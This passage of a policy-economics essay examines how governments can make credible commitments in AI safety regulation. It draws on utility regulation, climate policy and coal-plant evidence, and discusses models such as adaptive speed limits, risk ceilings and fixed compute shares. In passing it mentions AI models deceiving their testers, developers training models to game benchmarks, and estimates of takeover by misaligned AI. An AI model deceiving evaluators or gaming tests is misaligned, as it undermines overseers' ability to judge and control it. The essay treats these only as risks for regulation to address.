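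Electric utilities have faced this danger for decades, because a finished power plant is worth little anywhere else. A regulator can let a utility charge enough to cover fuel and wages but not the cost of building the plant, and the utility will still do better to run it than to close it. *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process* (Blackman and Zeckhauser, 1992) describes how American regulators refused to let utilities recover some of their spending on nuclear plants, often by ruling it imprudent. According to a 1987 government estimate, these refusals totaled $2–3 billion and would reach $5–6 billion, about 6% of what utilities had invested in nuclear plants since 1974. Regulators could also reduce profits less openly. The real return on new utility investment averaged less than 2% a year between 1974 and 1987.

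Blackman and Zeckhauser conclude that even a regulator who cares only about consumers should commit to repaying investors, because otherwise investors will not build the plants. They think regulators have kept their word mainly because they would need more investment later. The same need should protect AI developers, since they keep building new models and a government that cheated them would soon notice the effect. Blackman and Zeckhauser also recommend technologies that need small, repeated investments. In AI, a yearly audit puts less money at risk at one time than a secure data centre built to one government's specification.

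A government can sometimes avoid the problem by paying earlier. *Climate Policy without Commitment* (2010) shows that if a government can subsidize research optimally today, it does not need to make believable promises about future climate policy. In the example above, the government could cover the developer's costs as the work proceeded. But it would have to judge which safety research was worth funding before seeing the results, whereas a reward for success leaves more of that judgement to the developer.

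### When no company prepares

Companies may also deliberately not invest, so that the regulator has to abandon a rule. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) describes this problem for rules that work only if companies first make irreversible investments to reduce the cost of complying.

Suppose a strict safety rule would prevent $1 billion of harm, and each of five developers must spend $100 million to comply. If they all prepare, society gains $500 million after their costs. If none prepares, enforcing the rule would shut down AI services worth $3 billion, so the government postpones it. Each developer foresees this and doesn't spend the $100 million. A developer that prepared alone would waste its money, because shutting down the other four would still be too expensive.

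That last step depends on customers being unable to switch developers easily. If the prepared developer could serve its rivals' customers, the government could enforce the rule with little harm to the public, and the prepared developer would profit. The threat is weaker when AI models are close substitutes and one company has enough chips to take on many new users.

Gersbach and Glazer find that an emissions tax may not solve the problem but tradeable permits can. With permits, all companies may invest and the government may go through with the rule, even if nobody trades a permit and the price is low. This is plausibly because the market sets the price of permits. If no company has prepared, the government can give in and cut a tax, but the price of a permit rises because many companies need one. An unprepared company can also buy permits instead of closing, so it can't threaten the government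 with a shutdown.

The remedy would be hard to copy for AI safety, because one developer's careful testing does not make a rival's model less dangerous the way one company's clean factory can offset another's pollution.

### Whether the EU gave in to unprepared companies

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the EU's last-minute postponement of its high-risk AI duties to missing technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and the arrangements for checking whether systems complied. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The official explanation is therefore practical, although the postponement looks at first like a government giving in.

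Missing standards explain the delay better than hold-up does. In a hold-up, companies know what to do and choose not to do it, but these companies lacked the standards that would have turned the law's general requirements into specific procedures. Governments had also missed their own deadlines. The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and a government that was only giving in to industry pressure would have been less likely to add that ban.

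Lawmakers had an obvious interest in giving a technical reason for the delay, and some companies may have prepared less because they expected it. The new deadline of December 2027 will be a better test. If the standards are ready by then but companies are not, and the EU postpones the duties again, hold-up will be the more likely explanation. The National Law Review warned companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause, but companies have now seen that they can benefit from waiting, whatever caused the first delay.

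### A test for committing or waiting

The choice between commitment and flexibility depends on which mistake costs more. Suppose a rule will set how many weeks of outside testing a new model needs before release. If legislators fix the number now, later evidence may show that it should have been higher or lower. Let v be the typical size of that correction and k the cost of being off target. If the cost grows with the square of the error, then:

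expected cost of committing = (1/2) × k × v²

When the government keeps a rule flexible, developers doubt the rule and invest less in safety. Let H be the value to the public of the investment lost this way. The government should commit when H is larger than (1/2)kv².

If k is 2 and costs are in millions of dollars, a rule that is one week off target costs $1 million and one that is five weeks off costs $25 million. If the typical correction is five weeks, the government should therefore commit when H is above $25 million. The table shows how this threshold changes.

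| Typical correction (v) | Threshold for H if k = 1 ($ million) | If k = 2 | If k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 weeks | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 weeks | 50 | 100 | 200 |

Suppose five developers doubt the rule, and each would therefore skip safety work worth a net $8 million to the public. H is then $40 million, and the government should commit. If three of the five would do the work anyway, H falls to $16 million, and the government should stay flexible.

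Rapid progress in AI raises v, because a test designed for this year's models may miss what next year's can do. A longer commitment also raises v. If the right rule drifts at random, the typical correction doubles when the commitment lasts four times as long, so the cost of committing quadruples. The cost of error, k, is high when a mistake could keep a valuable product off the market or let a dangerous one through. The formula treats both mistakes as equally costly, which describes catastrophic risks poorly. If being too lenient could cause permanent harm, a government that commits should choose a stricter rule than its best guess of the right one.

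H is largest for expensive safety work that only the rule would make worthwhile. It is small for work that customers already demand or that developers need for their own security. It could be negative if unsettled rules were leading developers to start early in the hope of shaping the standard. Developers also have to believe the commitment. If they expect the government to break it, the public gets the drawbacks of a rigid rule without the investment.

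*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and add specific rules over time. Specific rules give developers more certainty but go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. The recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, which corresponds to a large v in the test. It also assumes that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, which corresponds to a small H. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that more specific rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

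The assumption about uncertainty is easier to doubt. A large developer can survive not knowing the rules, but it may still postpone building an audit system until it knows them. Schuett and colleagues recommend combining broad principles with close supervision from the start. This avoids some of the delay because developers have to show some safety work before the details are settled.

### How governments bind themselves

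Promises are more believable when breaking them is difficult or expensive. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many kinds of rules could work as long as something stopped officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, companies did not make long-term investments. According to *The Institutions of Regulation*, a main insight of their work is that the details of pricing and market entry become central only once institutions limit officials' discretion.

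By this standard, the American approach to frontier models is weak regardless of what its framework requires, because the framework is unpublished and developers cannot check whether officials are following it. But AI developers may need a shorter commitment than telephone companies do, because they can recover the cost of a model much faster than the cost of a network that stays in the ground for decades.

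A statute is usually harder to change than an executive order, because a legislature has to vote again. But New York and the EU have both shown how quickly a legislature can do that. Levy and Spiller found that a credible commitment may require an inflexible system, so a country whose laws are easy to amend may need some further restraint.

An independent agency can protect a policy from the next election. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi, 2005) studies how such agencies spread across Europe, from a few in the early 1980s to many by the end of the century. Governments created them partly to reassure investors in newly privatized utilities, and partly to stop their successors from undoing their policies. *Credible carbon policy* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2003) compares climate policy with monetary policy and also proposes a new institution to make promises believable.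 An AI agency would have a harder job than a central bank with an inflation target, because no single number measures whether AI is safe.

Contracts let a company sue the government if it breaks a promise. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, attribute Britain's success in telephone regulation to its courts' tradition of upholding contracts. That tradition reassured investors even when ministers and regulators changed.

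A contract can also compensate investors for a change in policy. Ismer and Neuhoff (2009) propose that governments sell contracts that let the holder sell carbon allowances to the government at a fixed price. If the fixed price were $50 and the market price fell to $30, the holder would gain $20 per allowance. The government would therefore lose money if it let the carbon price collapse, which makes its promise to support the price more credible.

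The same idea could support rule-specific safety work. In the worked example, a developer that started the safety project today would lose $80 million if legislators chose the lenient rule. If the government agreed to cover that loss, the developer's average profit from investing now would rise from $20 million to $60 million, the same as from waiting. Any small cost of delay would then make starting today the better choice. With even odds of each rule, the government would expect to pay $40 million, so the contract would be worthwhile only if the public gained at least that much from the early safety work.

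Grandfathering protects money that companies have already spent by exempting existing investments from later changes in the law. Exempting models could lead developers to rush to train them before the rules change, so a government could limit grandfathering to compliance systems. For example, a developer that built its audit records to the 2028 format could keep using that format for five years, even if the required format changed. This would protect the developer's investment in safety without excusing any model from an audit.

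*Credible commitment in carbon policy* (Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski, 2012) reviews several of these devices for climate policy, including long-term legislation, an independent carbon agency and financial stakes for investors. It describes the devices as partial remedies that leave some room for adjustment. It traces regulatory uncertainty to strategic behaviour by governments and companies, political swings, and new information about damage and costs. Commitment can reduce the uncertainty that comes from strategy and politics, but if it also stops the government from responding to new information, it removes useful uncertainty.

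### Safety requirements that developers would choose

Companies may want a binding rule because it also binds their business partners. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine. Each can make the system safer at its own expense, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement. But the two share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

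In the simplest version, the final product earns one unit of revenue per unit of safety. The table shows what happens if the two companies split the revenue equally.

| Safety floor | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
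| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no floor, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. A floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone makes the product slightly less safe. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless, so it does no safety work and leaves the whole cost to the specialist, which loses almost all of its profit. When the two companies split revenue equally, any floor for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no floor at all. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor reduces safety in this way.

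Suitable floors for both companies double the product's safety and raise each company's profit by a third. An informal agreement could not achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised. A binding rule removes that temptation, so both companies would be willing to pay for it. This may help explain why some AI companies call for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies chose performance as well as safety. Floors again backfired when they fell mainly on the specialist and were slightly below the level of safety the companies would have reached anyway. The floors that benefited both companies were roughly equal for the two.

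The gains in profit depend on customers paying more for a safer product, which is less likely when the harm would fall on other people. They also depend on the regulator enforcing the floors. If the developer expected officials to excuse an unprepared specialist, the floors would no longer guarantee the specialist's share of the work. In the model, a weak rule for the companies that adapt AI could be worse than no rule, so the results do not support committing to a rule early regardless of its strength.

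### The risk of committing to a bad rule

Early rules are likely to contain mistakes, and the measures that make a government's commitment credible also make those mistakes harder to correct. Critics think this has already happened with the EU's AI Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act regulates too much and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems. She calls the 2026 amendment "more cosmetic than real" because, in her view, it gained time without fixing these faults.

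Industry may also write the rules to suit itself. Regulators know less about frontier AI than developers do, so they have to rely on the companies for information. In Europe, standards organisations settle much of the practical detail. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make these organisations' work on AI more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request suggests that outsiders have found it hard to check whether companies have slanted the standards, though it does not show that any companies have done so.

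The test can include this risk. If a rule is off target by b from the day it is adopted, the expected cost of committing rises to (1/2)k(v² + b²). With k at 2 and both v and b at 5, the threshold for H doubles from $25 million to $50 million. A government that suspects industry has written the rule should demand a much larger gain in safety investment before making the rule hard to change.

If governments wait, companies can still lobby against the rule, and by then they may have larger businesses to protect. They can also weaken the rule by failing to prepare for it. The case for early commitment is strongest for requirements that legislators are unlikely to get badly wrong but that developers would otherwise put off. For example, a law could set the date when outside audits begin and who must undergo them, without specifying the methods auditors use.

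## The case for committing to rules that adjust

A government can commit to an adjustable rule instead of a fixed requirement. The rule specifies in advance how its requirements will change as evidence arrives, so developers know how the government will respond to new information, although they don't know what that information will be.

Suppose the right amount of outside testing before a release is equally likely to be 5 weeks or 15, and a requirement that misses the right amount costs $1 million times the square of the error in weeks. A law that fixes the requirement at 10 weeks will be off by 5 in either case, which costs $25 million. Another law might require 15 weeks if a named evaluation finds that models can deceive their testers, and 5 weeks if it doesn't. That law costs nothing when the evaluation is right and $100 million when it is wrong, because the requirement is then off by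 10 weeks. If the evaluation is wrong a tenth of the time, the expected cost is $10 million. The adjustable law has a lower expected cost than the fixed one as long as the evaluation is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

### Rules that adjust by formula

Jakob and Brunner's (2014) *Optimal Commitment Under Uncertainty* studies this idea for climate policy. It models a regulator and firms that do not yet know how much damage emissions will cause. A regulator that commits to a fixed cut in emissions is less exposed to time inconsistency, but cannot use what it later learns about the damage. A fixed target therefore never gives the best possible outcome, but committing to a rule that links the size of the cut to the damage can.

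The formula should depend on something that companies cannot easily influence. If a testing requirement became easier whenever few developers were ready for it, developers could weaken the rule by not preparing, which would recreate the hold-up problem. Linking the requirement to how dangerous the models are is better, but developers would still have some influence because they train the models and often run the tests.

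An adjustable rule can still give developers a reason to wait. Suppose the evidence determined, through a fixed formula, whether the strict or lenient rule from the worked example applied, and each was equally likely. The developer would still gain $40 million by delaying the safety project until the evidence arrived. The formula removes only the developer's uncertainty about how politicians will respond to that evidence.

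Legislators could weaken the incentive to wait by limiting how lenient the formula can become. If the safety project were worth $60 million under the most lenient setting, instead of $20 million, the gain from waiting would fall to $20 million. If it were worth $100 million, which is what the project costs, there would be no gain from waiting.

### How an adaptive speed limit works

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines which adjustable rule a government should choose when it doesn't know what an AI company knows or how much risk the company wants to take. In the paper's model, a technology is either good or bad, and scaling it up increases the benefits if it is good and the harm if it is bad. The company decides how far to scale the technology up, through development or deployment, and can never scale it back down.

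The company and the regulator can learn which it is by scaling up or by letting time pass. Scaling up is risky because it is permanent, while waiting delays the benefits. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model of AI adoption, learning happens only over time, and in Gans's it happens only through use. Koh and Sanguanmoo include both and let them interact, since a side effect might become visible only after a technology has run at a large scale for long enough. The company always knows at least as much as the regulator.

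An adaptive speed limit caps the technology's scale at each date. The cap can rise as the regulator learns more, but it never falls. The company pays no tax or penalty below the cap and may not go above it. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now.

Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of being dangerous. At full deployment, it would bring $10 billion of benefits a year if it is safe and cause $20 billion of harm a year if it is dangerous. The system will run for two years. Regulators could learn whether it is dangerous from a year of use at a tenth of full scale, but not from waiting without using it. Immediate full deployment is worth $2 billion to the public on average, while starting at a tenth and expanding only if the system proves safe is worth $6.5 billion. The adaptive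 speed limit is therefore a cap of 10% in the first year, which rises to 100% in the second if the system is safe and otherwise stays at 10%.

Without the cap, a company that bore only half of the harm would deploy fully at once, because it would expect to earn $8 billion that way and $7.1 billion by starting small.

### Why it gives the best guarantee

The first theorem is that no other rule guarantees the public more in the worst case than the speed limit does. The worst case covers any knowledge and any appetite for risk that the model allows the company to have. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than direct control by the regulator, which is worth $6.5 billion in the example. The speed limit achieves the same value if the company goes as fast as the cap allows.

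A company might instead go slower, for instance because its own tests have found a danger. In the model, the company gives harm less weight relative to benefits than the public does, so any caution that is worthwhile for the company is also worthwhile for the public. Private information can make the result better than the guarantee but not worse. In the example, a company that privately knew from the start whether the system was dangerous would never release a dangerous one, and the public's average gain would rise from $6.5 billion to $7.7 billion.

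### Why a government would keep it

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator would want to change the rule later. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe three ways a rule can fail this test. The company may stop or continue to influence the next version of the rule. The regulator may have designed the rule for a possibility that it has since ruled out. Or the regulator may have no reason to follow through once the technology has reached a certain scale.

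The adaptive speed limit is provably the only rule that offers the best worst-case guarantee and avoids all three problems, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Any other rule with the same guarantee would need the same cap and would have to let the company reach it without a net penalty, but it could charge the company different amounts at different levels below the cap.

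If the charges fell as the company scaled up, the company would have an extra reason to continue after bad news. A regulator who saw this would want to flatten the charges so that the company would stop earlier and do less harm. The speed limit involves no charges, and at each date it allows what the regulator would choose then anyway.

This avoids time inconsistency partly because the company never has to sink money into complying. The regulator in the model promises no reward for safety work, so it is not tempted to withhold one later. The theorem therefore does not show that a government would keep a promise to pay for safety investment.

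### The assumptions behind the speed limit

The model assumes that nobody can scale the technology back. This is true of published model weights, but Anthropic withdrew two AI models in June 2026. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out rivals who might ignore the limit. Finally, it assumes the technology is either good or bad at every scale, whereas a real AI system might be safe in limited use and dangerous in wide use.

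The guarantee depends on the assumption that the company is more willing to take risks than the public, which is plausible for many AI developers. A company more cautious than the public might scale up a beneficial technology too slowly, and a cap cannot make it go faster.

In an extension of the model, the technology can become safer over time, for example because researchers find ways to reduce its risks. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule, as long as dangers are no easier to fix at a larger scale. But the model takes these improvements as given, so it cannot show how much a company would spend on safety research.

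Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be or who should set it. They think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, and that AI may still be some distance from needing any policy action. An adaptive speed limit could therefore start well above what developers can build today.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for development

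A government could also limit the risk itself and let developers advance as fast as their safety research allows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can combine such a limit with a promise not to delay AI for too long. A risk ceiling caps the monthly risk of catastrophe. To keep a foreign rival from taking the lead, a development deadline limits how many months late any level of capability may arrive.

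Both ideas come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its example is a cap of 1% a month on the existential risk that each company creates, as judged by outside assessors. The group estimates that a foreign rival could close the gap in roughly twelve months if the leading developers stopped.

In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The risk at any moment is:

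monthly risk = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of running the current model for a month, k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and speed is how fast capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the risk. A slower developer spends more months at each level of danger, so slowing down helps mainly if the extra time produces safety knowledge.

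Gan's scenario starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. The ceiling on the combined risk from three companies is about 4.9% a month, or 1.6% each.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have about 57 times the permitted risk, so the risk would have to be halved about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take 17.2 months before rounding. The developer has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and a delay of 12 months is permitted.

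The 2.9-month figure depends on how productive safety research is. Gan fits a value for this productivity to one of the AI Futures Project's judgments, then asks how far below that value the true productivity could be.

| Productivity of safety research (fitted value = 1) | Shortest time needed to meet the ceiling (months) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 |
| 0.75 | 22.9 |
| 0.57 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 34.4 |
| 0.25 | 68.7 |

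If productivity might be below 0.57, no policy can guarantee that the government will keep both promises. Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the next model.

One plan is sure to work if productivity is at least 0.69. The developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the developer can match its original pace with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50% and put the rest into safety research. Gan leaves open whether any plan works if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

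At a productivity of 0.69, this plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%. But customers get no service until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the government knew that productivity was at least 1, it could use a version of the plan in which customers lose only 4.1%. Measuring how well safety research works would therefore reduce customers' losses from the two promises and make the promises easier to keep.

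The plan also relies on early safety research remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge were lost, the plan would require safety research to be more productive than the fitted value.

### Fixing shares of computing power

A simpler rule would require developers to devote fixed shares of their computing power to safety research, capability research and serving customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks how much a regulator loses by fixing these shares before it knows how safety research works.

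The exercise covers 13 possible safety technologies. They differ in how productive safety research is, how well its lessons carry over to stronger models and whether the danger continues after the final model arrives. In three of them, safety work also makes AI more capable. The regulator must keep the delay and the loss to customers within set limits under all 13. For each technology, Gan compares the chance of catastrophe under the regulator's choice with the lowest chance the regulator could have achieved using fixed shares if it had known the technology.

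In the ten cases where safety work does not advance capabilities, not knowing the technology adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The regulator can work out in advance how much delay and lost service each rule will cause, and the best rule within the limits is almost the same in every case. When safety work does advance capabilities, the maximum increase is about 5 to 8 points, depending on the limits and on how much computing power customers can use. AI then arrives sooner than planned and customers lose less service, so a regulator that had known this could have required more safety research.

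In Gan's main case, one fixed rule gives capability research 50% of computing power, safety research 14.5% and customers the rest. Learning whether safety work advances capabilities would reduce this rule's largest loss from 5.9 points to zero, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. The first result matters because some real safety work does advance capabilities.

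The rule can be unsafe even if not knowing the technology causes only a small loss. If safety research were only a quarter as productive as the fitted value, the chance of catastrophe would be 96.8% under this rule and 97.9% without it. No other affordable rule with fixed shares would do much better.

The shares could also change on a schedule. When the regulator knows the technology, the best constant safety share that customers can afford to fund lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. A schedule that starts by putting more than a third of computing power into safety research, then reduces the share as capability rises, lowers the chance to 51% at the same cost to customers. Developers would still know in advance what each stage required.

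### Judgments behind the numbers

The inputs to both of Gan's papers are judgments. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan fits this value to the AI Futures Project's view that a strict safety regime would lower the chance from 75% to 40%, and also assumes that this regime amounts to a 12-month pause at the start.

Other forecasters put the danger much lower. Gan cites a group that estimates a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median answers of 5% to 10%. Changing this figure does not affect the 0.57 threshold in the papers, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the chance were 25% and the ceiling stayed the same, the final model would need about 3.6 halvings instead of 5.8, and the threshold would fall to about 0.35.

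The structure of the argument is therefore more useful than the exact thresholds. A government that promises both low risk and a short delay also makes a claim about how productive safety research is.

### What each rule leaves uncertain for a developer

| Rule | What the developer knows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement set by a formula | How evidence will change the requirement | Level: how strict it will be |
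| Adaptive speed limit | What it may build now, and that the cap will not fall | Level and timing: how far and how soon the cap will rise |
| Risk ceiling | How much risk it may create | Timing and cost: how much safety research the next model will need |
| Fixed shares of computing power | How it must divide its computing power | Mainly how safe its models will be |

A risk ceiling can leave the timing of AI very uncertain. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays AI by 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter of it.

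Fixed shares make development dates much more predictable, but the public bears the uncertainty about safety. If developers learned nothing from safety research, one set of fixed shares that slowed development by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because developers would spend longer running dangerous models.

A risk ceiling could lead developers to do general safety research earlier than a formula tied to outside evidence would. Under the formula, a developer can learn how strict the rule will be by waiting, but under a risk ceiling it has to do safety research to find out how quickly it can release its next model. As in Crouzet and Eberly's model, uncertainty that only investment can resolve is a reason to invest early. Gan's papers do not test this, because the developer in them simply follows the rule.

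An adaptive speed limit partly protects capability investment, because a developer never has to undo what it has legally built. The June 2026 export directive gave no such protection. With an adaptive limit, though, a developer planning a data centre for a much larger model would have to guess when the cap would rise.

### When adjustment creates uncertainty

Adjustable rules may replace one uncertain decision with many. Suppose developers spend a total of $4 million adapting to each change in the testing requirement, the right number of weeks of testing drifts at random by about 4 weeks a year, and errors cost the same as before. Frequent updates then reduce the errors but increase the cost of adapting.

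| Time between updates | Average yearly cost of errors ($ million) | Yearly cost of adapting ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| 6 months | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 year | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 years | 16 | 2 | 18 |

The best interval here is about eight and a half months. Updating every three months is as costly as updating every two years.

Companies may also learn to exploit the rule. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error and copy profitable rivals. The firms could do more than the law required, stay just inside the legal limit, look for loopholes or openly break the rules. The table compares five ways of regulating them, with results averaged over 30 runs each. Rule churn measures how much the rules changed.

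| Type of regulation | Share of firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers | Rule churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rules that never change | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Precise rules that never change | 0.411 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Precise rules with ordinary updates | 0.409 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Rules set by a regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Updated rules designed to prevent gaming | 0.380 | 0.177 | 0.200 |

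Ordinary updates reduced harm slightly but had no clear effect on how many firms stayed close to the limit. The learning regulator reduced harm further, but changed its rules far more than any other. The design against gaming made audits less predictable and triggered a review when there were signs of actual harm. It did better on all three measures without more audits. The reviews mattered more, since removing them raised harm to 0.197, while removing the unpredictability raised it only to 0.179.

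Vague rules produced the least harm, perhaps because firms could not tell exactly where the limit was. Some uncertainty about a rule may therefore discourage firms from doing the bare minimum.

The firms in He's simulation are synthetic, and the costs and harms of their strategies are assumed. The firms also make no large investments that take years to pay off. The simulation supports the worry that a learning regulator may change its rules very often, but it does not test whether those changes delay investment.

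An adjustable rule also depends on politicians leaving its procedure alone, and a legislature could rewrite a formula as easily as any other part of a law. Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem eases this concern somewhat for speed limits, but only if the regulator shares the public's interests.

Choosing the evidence for adjustments is also difficult. A published benchmark is predictable, but developers can train their models to do well on it. Expert assessments are harder to manipulate, but they may change unexpectedly. If assessors doubled their estimate of a model's danger, a developer at Gan's risk ceiling would have to halve the model's estimated risk once more, which would take at least 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, even with all of its computing power in safety research. A law could limit how much the requirement may change at each review, but the government would then respond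 too slowly if the danger really had doubled.

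## What energy companies did when climate rules were unsettled

Economic models give conflicting predictions about how companies respond to unsettled rules. Data on real investments can help to settle three of the disagreements:

- Uncertainty might delay all investment, or only spending that a rule makes worthwhile.
- Companies might react to the range of possible rules, or mainly to whether they expect rules to become stricter or more lenient.
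- A government that has broken earlier promises might get less investment from the same rule than one that has kept them.

Energy companies are the closest comparison to AI developers because they have invested heavily for decades while governments adopted, contested and repealed pollution and climate rules. A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a coal plant's exhaust. It costs a lot, has little value anywhere else and produces no electricity to sell, so it pays off mainly if a rule limits the plant's pollution or charges the owner for it. An audit system built for Illinois's AI law is also expensive, has little value elsewhere and produces nothing to sell. By contrast, a power plant or a stronger AI model earns revenue under almost any rule, though a strict rule may reduce it.

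The comparison between power companies and AI developers works best for safety investments made to meet a specific rule. It works less well for protecting model weights, because a developer that guards its weights is protecting its own property, whereas a power company gains little from capturing sulphur dioxide that would otherwise drift into another state.

### Coal plants that waited for a court

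In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which covered power plants in 28 eastern states. Coal plants already needed a tradeable permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. From January 2010, plants under the new rule would need two permits per ton, but permits issued before 2010 would still cover a full ton each. A company could therefore profit by cutting its pollution early and saving its unused permits.

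Florida, Minnesota and Texas went to court, arguing that too little of their pollution reached other states to justify including them. In December 2008 the court excluded Minnesota but kept Florida and Texas in. For more than three years before that decision, plants in these states were less likely to face the rule than plants elsewhere in the region.

Dorsey's *Waiting for the Courts* (2019) uses this difference to study how uncertainty affects investment. Plants in the three states installed fewer scrubbers than other plants under the rule and reduced their pollution by 13% less on average. Many of them switched to scrubbers after the court ruled. Dorsey estimates that the delay raised the cost of compliance by $124 million.

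Instead of installing a scrubber, power companies could switch to coal with less sulphur, which raised running costs but needed little investment, or buy permits. Both choices left them free to install a scrubber later. An AI developer might similarly hire outside testers for one model and put off building a permanent audit department.

The table shows averages from an earlier draft, *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey, 2017). Emission rates are in pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel burned.

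| | Florida, Minnesota and Texas | Other states under the rule | States outside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-burning units | 81 | 880 | 200 |
| Share with a scrubber in 2004 | 40% | 15% | 42% |
| Emission rate in 2004 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.57 |
| Emission rate in 2009 | 0.63 | 1.08 | 0.53 |
| Reduction | 11% | 23% | 7% |

Units in the three states started out cleaner, so they had less pollution left to cut. Dorsey therefore compared them with units of similar age, location and earlier emissions, and still found that they reduced their emissions less. The gap remained when he looked only at companies that ran plants in both groups of states, which makes it unlikely that managers in Florida, Minnesota and Texas cared less about pollution. Plants in these states also had not lagged behind when an earlier national programme tightened in 2000.

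These checks make it likely that the lawsuit caused the difference. But the lawsuit both lowered the chance that the rule would apply and made the outcome less certain, and either change could have reduced investment. Suppose a scrubber costs $100 million and is worth $160 million to a plant that must comply and $20 million to one that doesn't have to. If the chance of having to comply is 90%, the scrubber is worth $146 million on average. At 50% it is worth $90 million, so the company would not install it even if it could learn nothing by waiting. The company would install the scrubber once the court decided that the rule covered the plant. The later switch to scrubbers therefore fits both explanations.

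Dorsey's own model has the same feature, because its predictions come from lowering the probability of a strict rule. His evidence clearly shows that companies delay pollution controls when they may not need them, but it is weaker evidence that the spread of possible outcomes causes the delay. His cost estimate is also sensitive to the method, since the 2017 draft put it at $252 million, about twice the published figure.

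The uncertainty continued after the court's decision. The EPA later replaced the rule with one that restricted trading between states and did not accept the old permits, which contributed to a collapse in permit prices. Companies that had cut pollution early and saved permits lost much of the reward they had expected.

### Plants that could close instead

Settling a rule early does not always reduce harm. In 2012 the EPA issued final standards for mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants, with enforcement due in 2016. Opponents took their challenge to the Supreme Court, but the EPA eventually enforced the standards.

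*Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2022) infers coal companies' beliefs about the standards from their decisions to install controls or close plants. At the lowest point, the companies seem to have put the chance of enforcement at 43%. In the paper's simulation, learning the outcome early would have raised the companies' profits by $1.39 billion, but it would also have raised the cost of pollution by between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion.

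Counting only those two effects, settling the question early would have produced anything from a gain of about $0.74 billion to a loss of about $0.39 billion. The result depends on coal plants being able to close. Gowrisankaran and colleagues find that if closures had been unlikely, settling the question early would have reduced pollution.

An AI developer might similarly respond to unsettled rules by not releasing a dangerous model, which would make the public safer even if the developer spent nothing on safety. This is less likely where developers are racing each other. The simulation's results also depend on how accurately it estimates beliefs that nobody observed directly.

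### Whether companies remember broken promises

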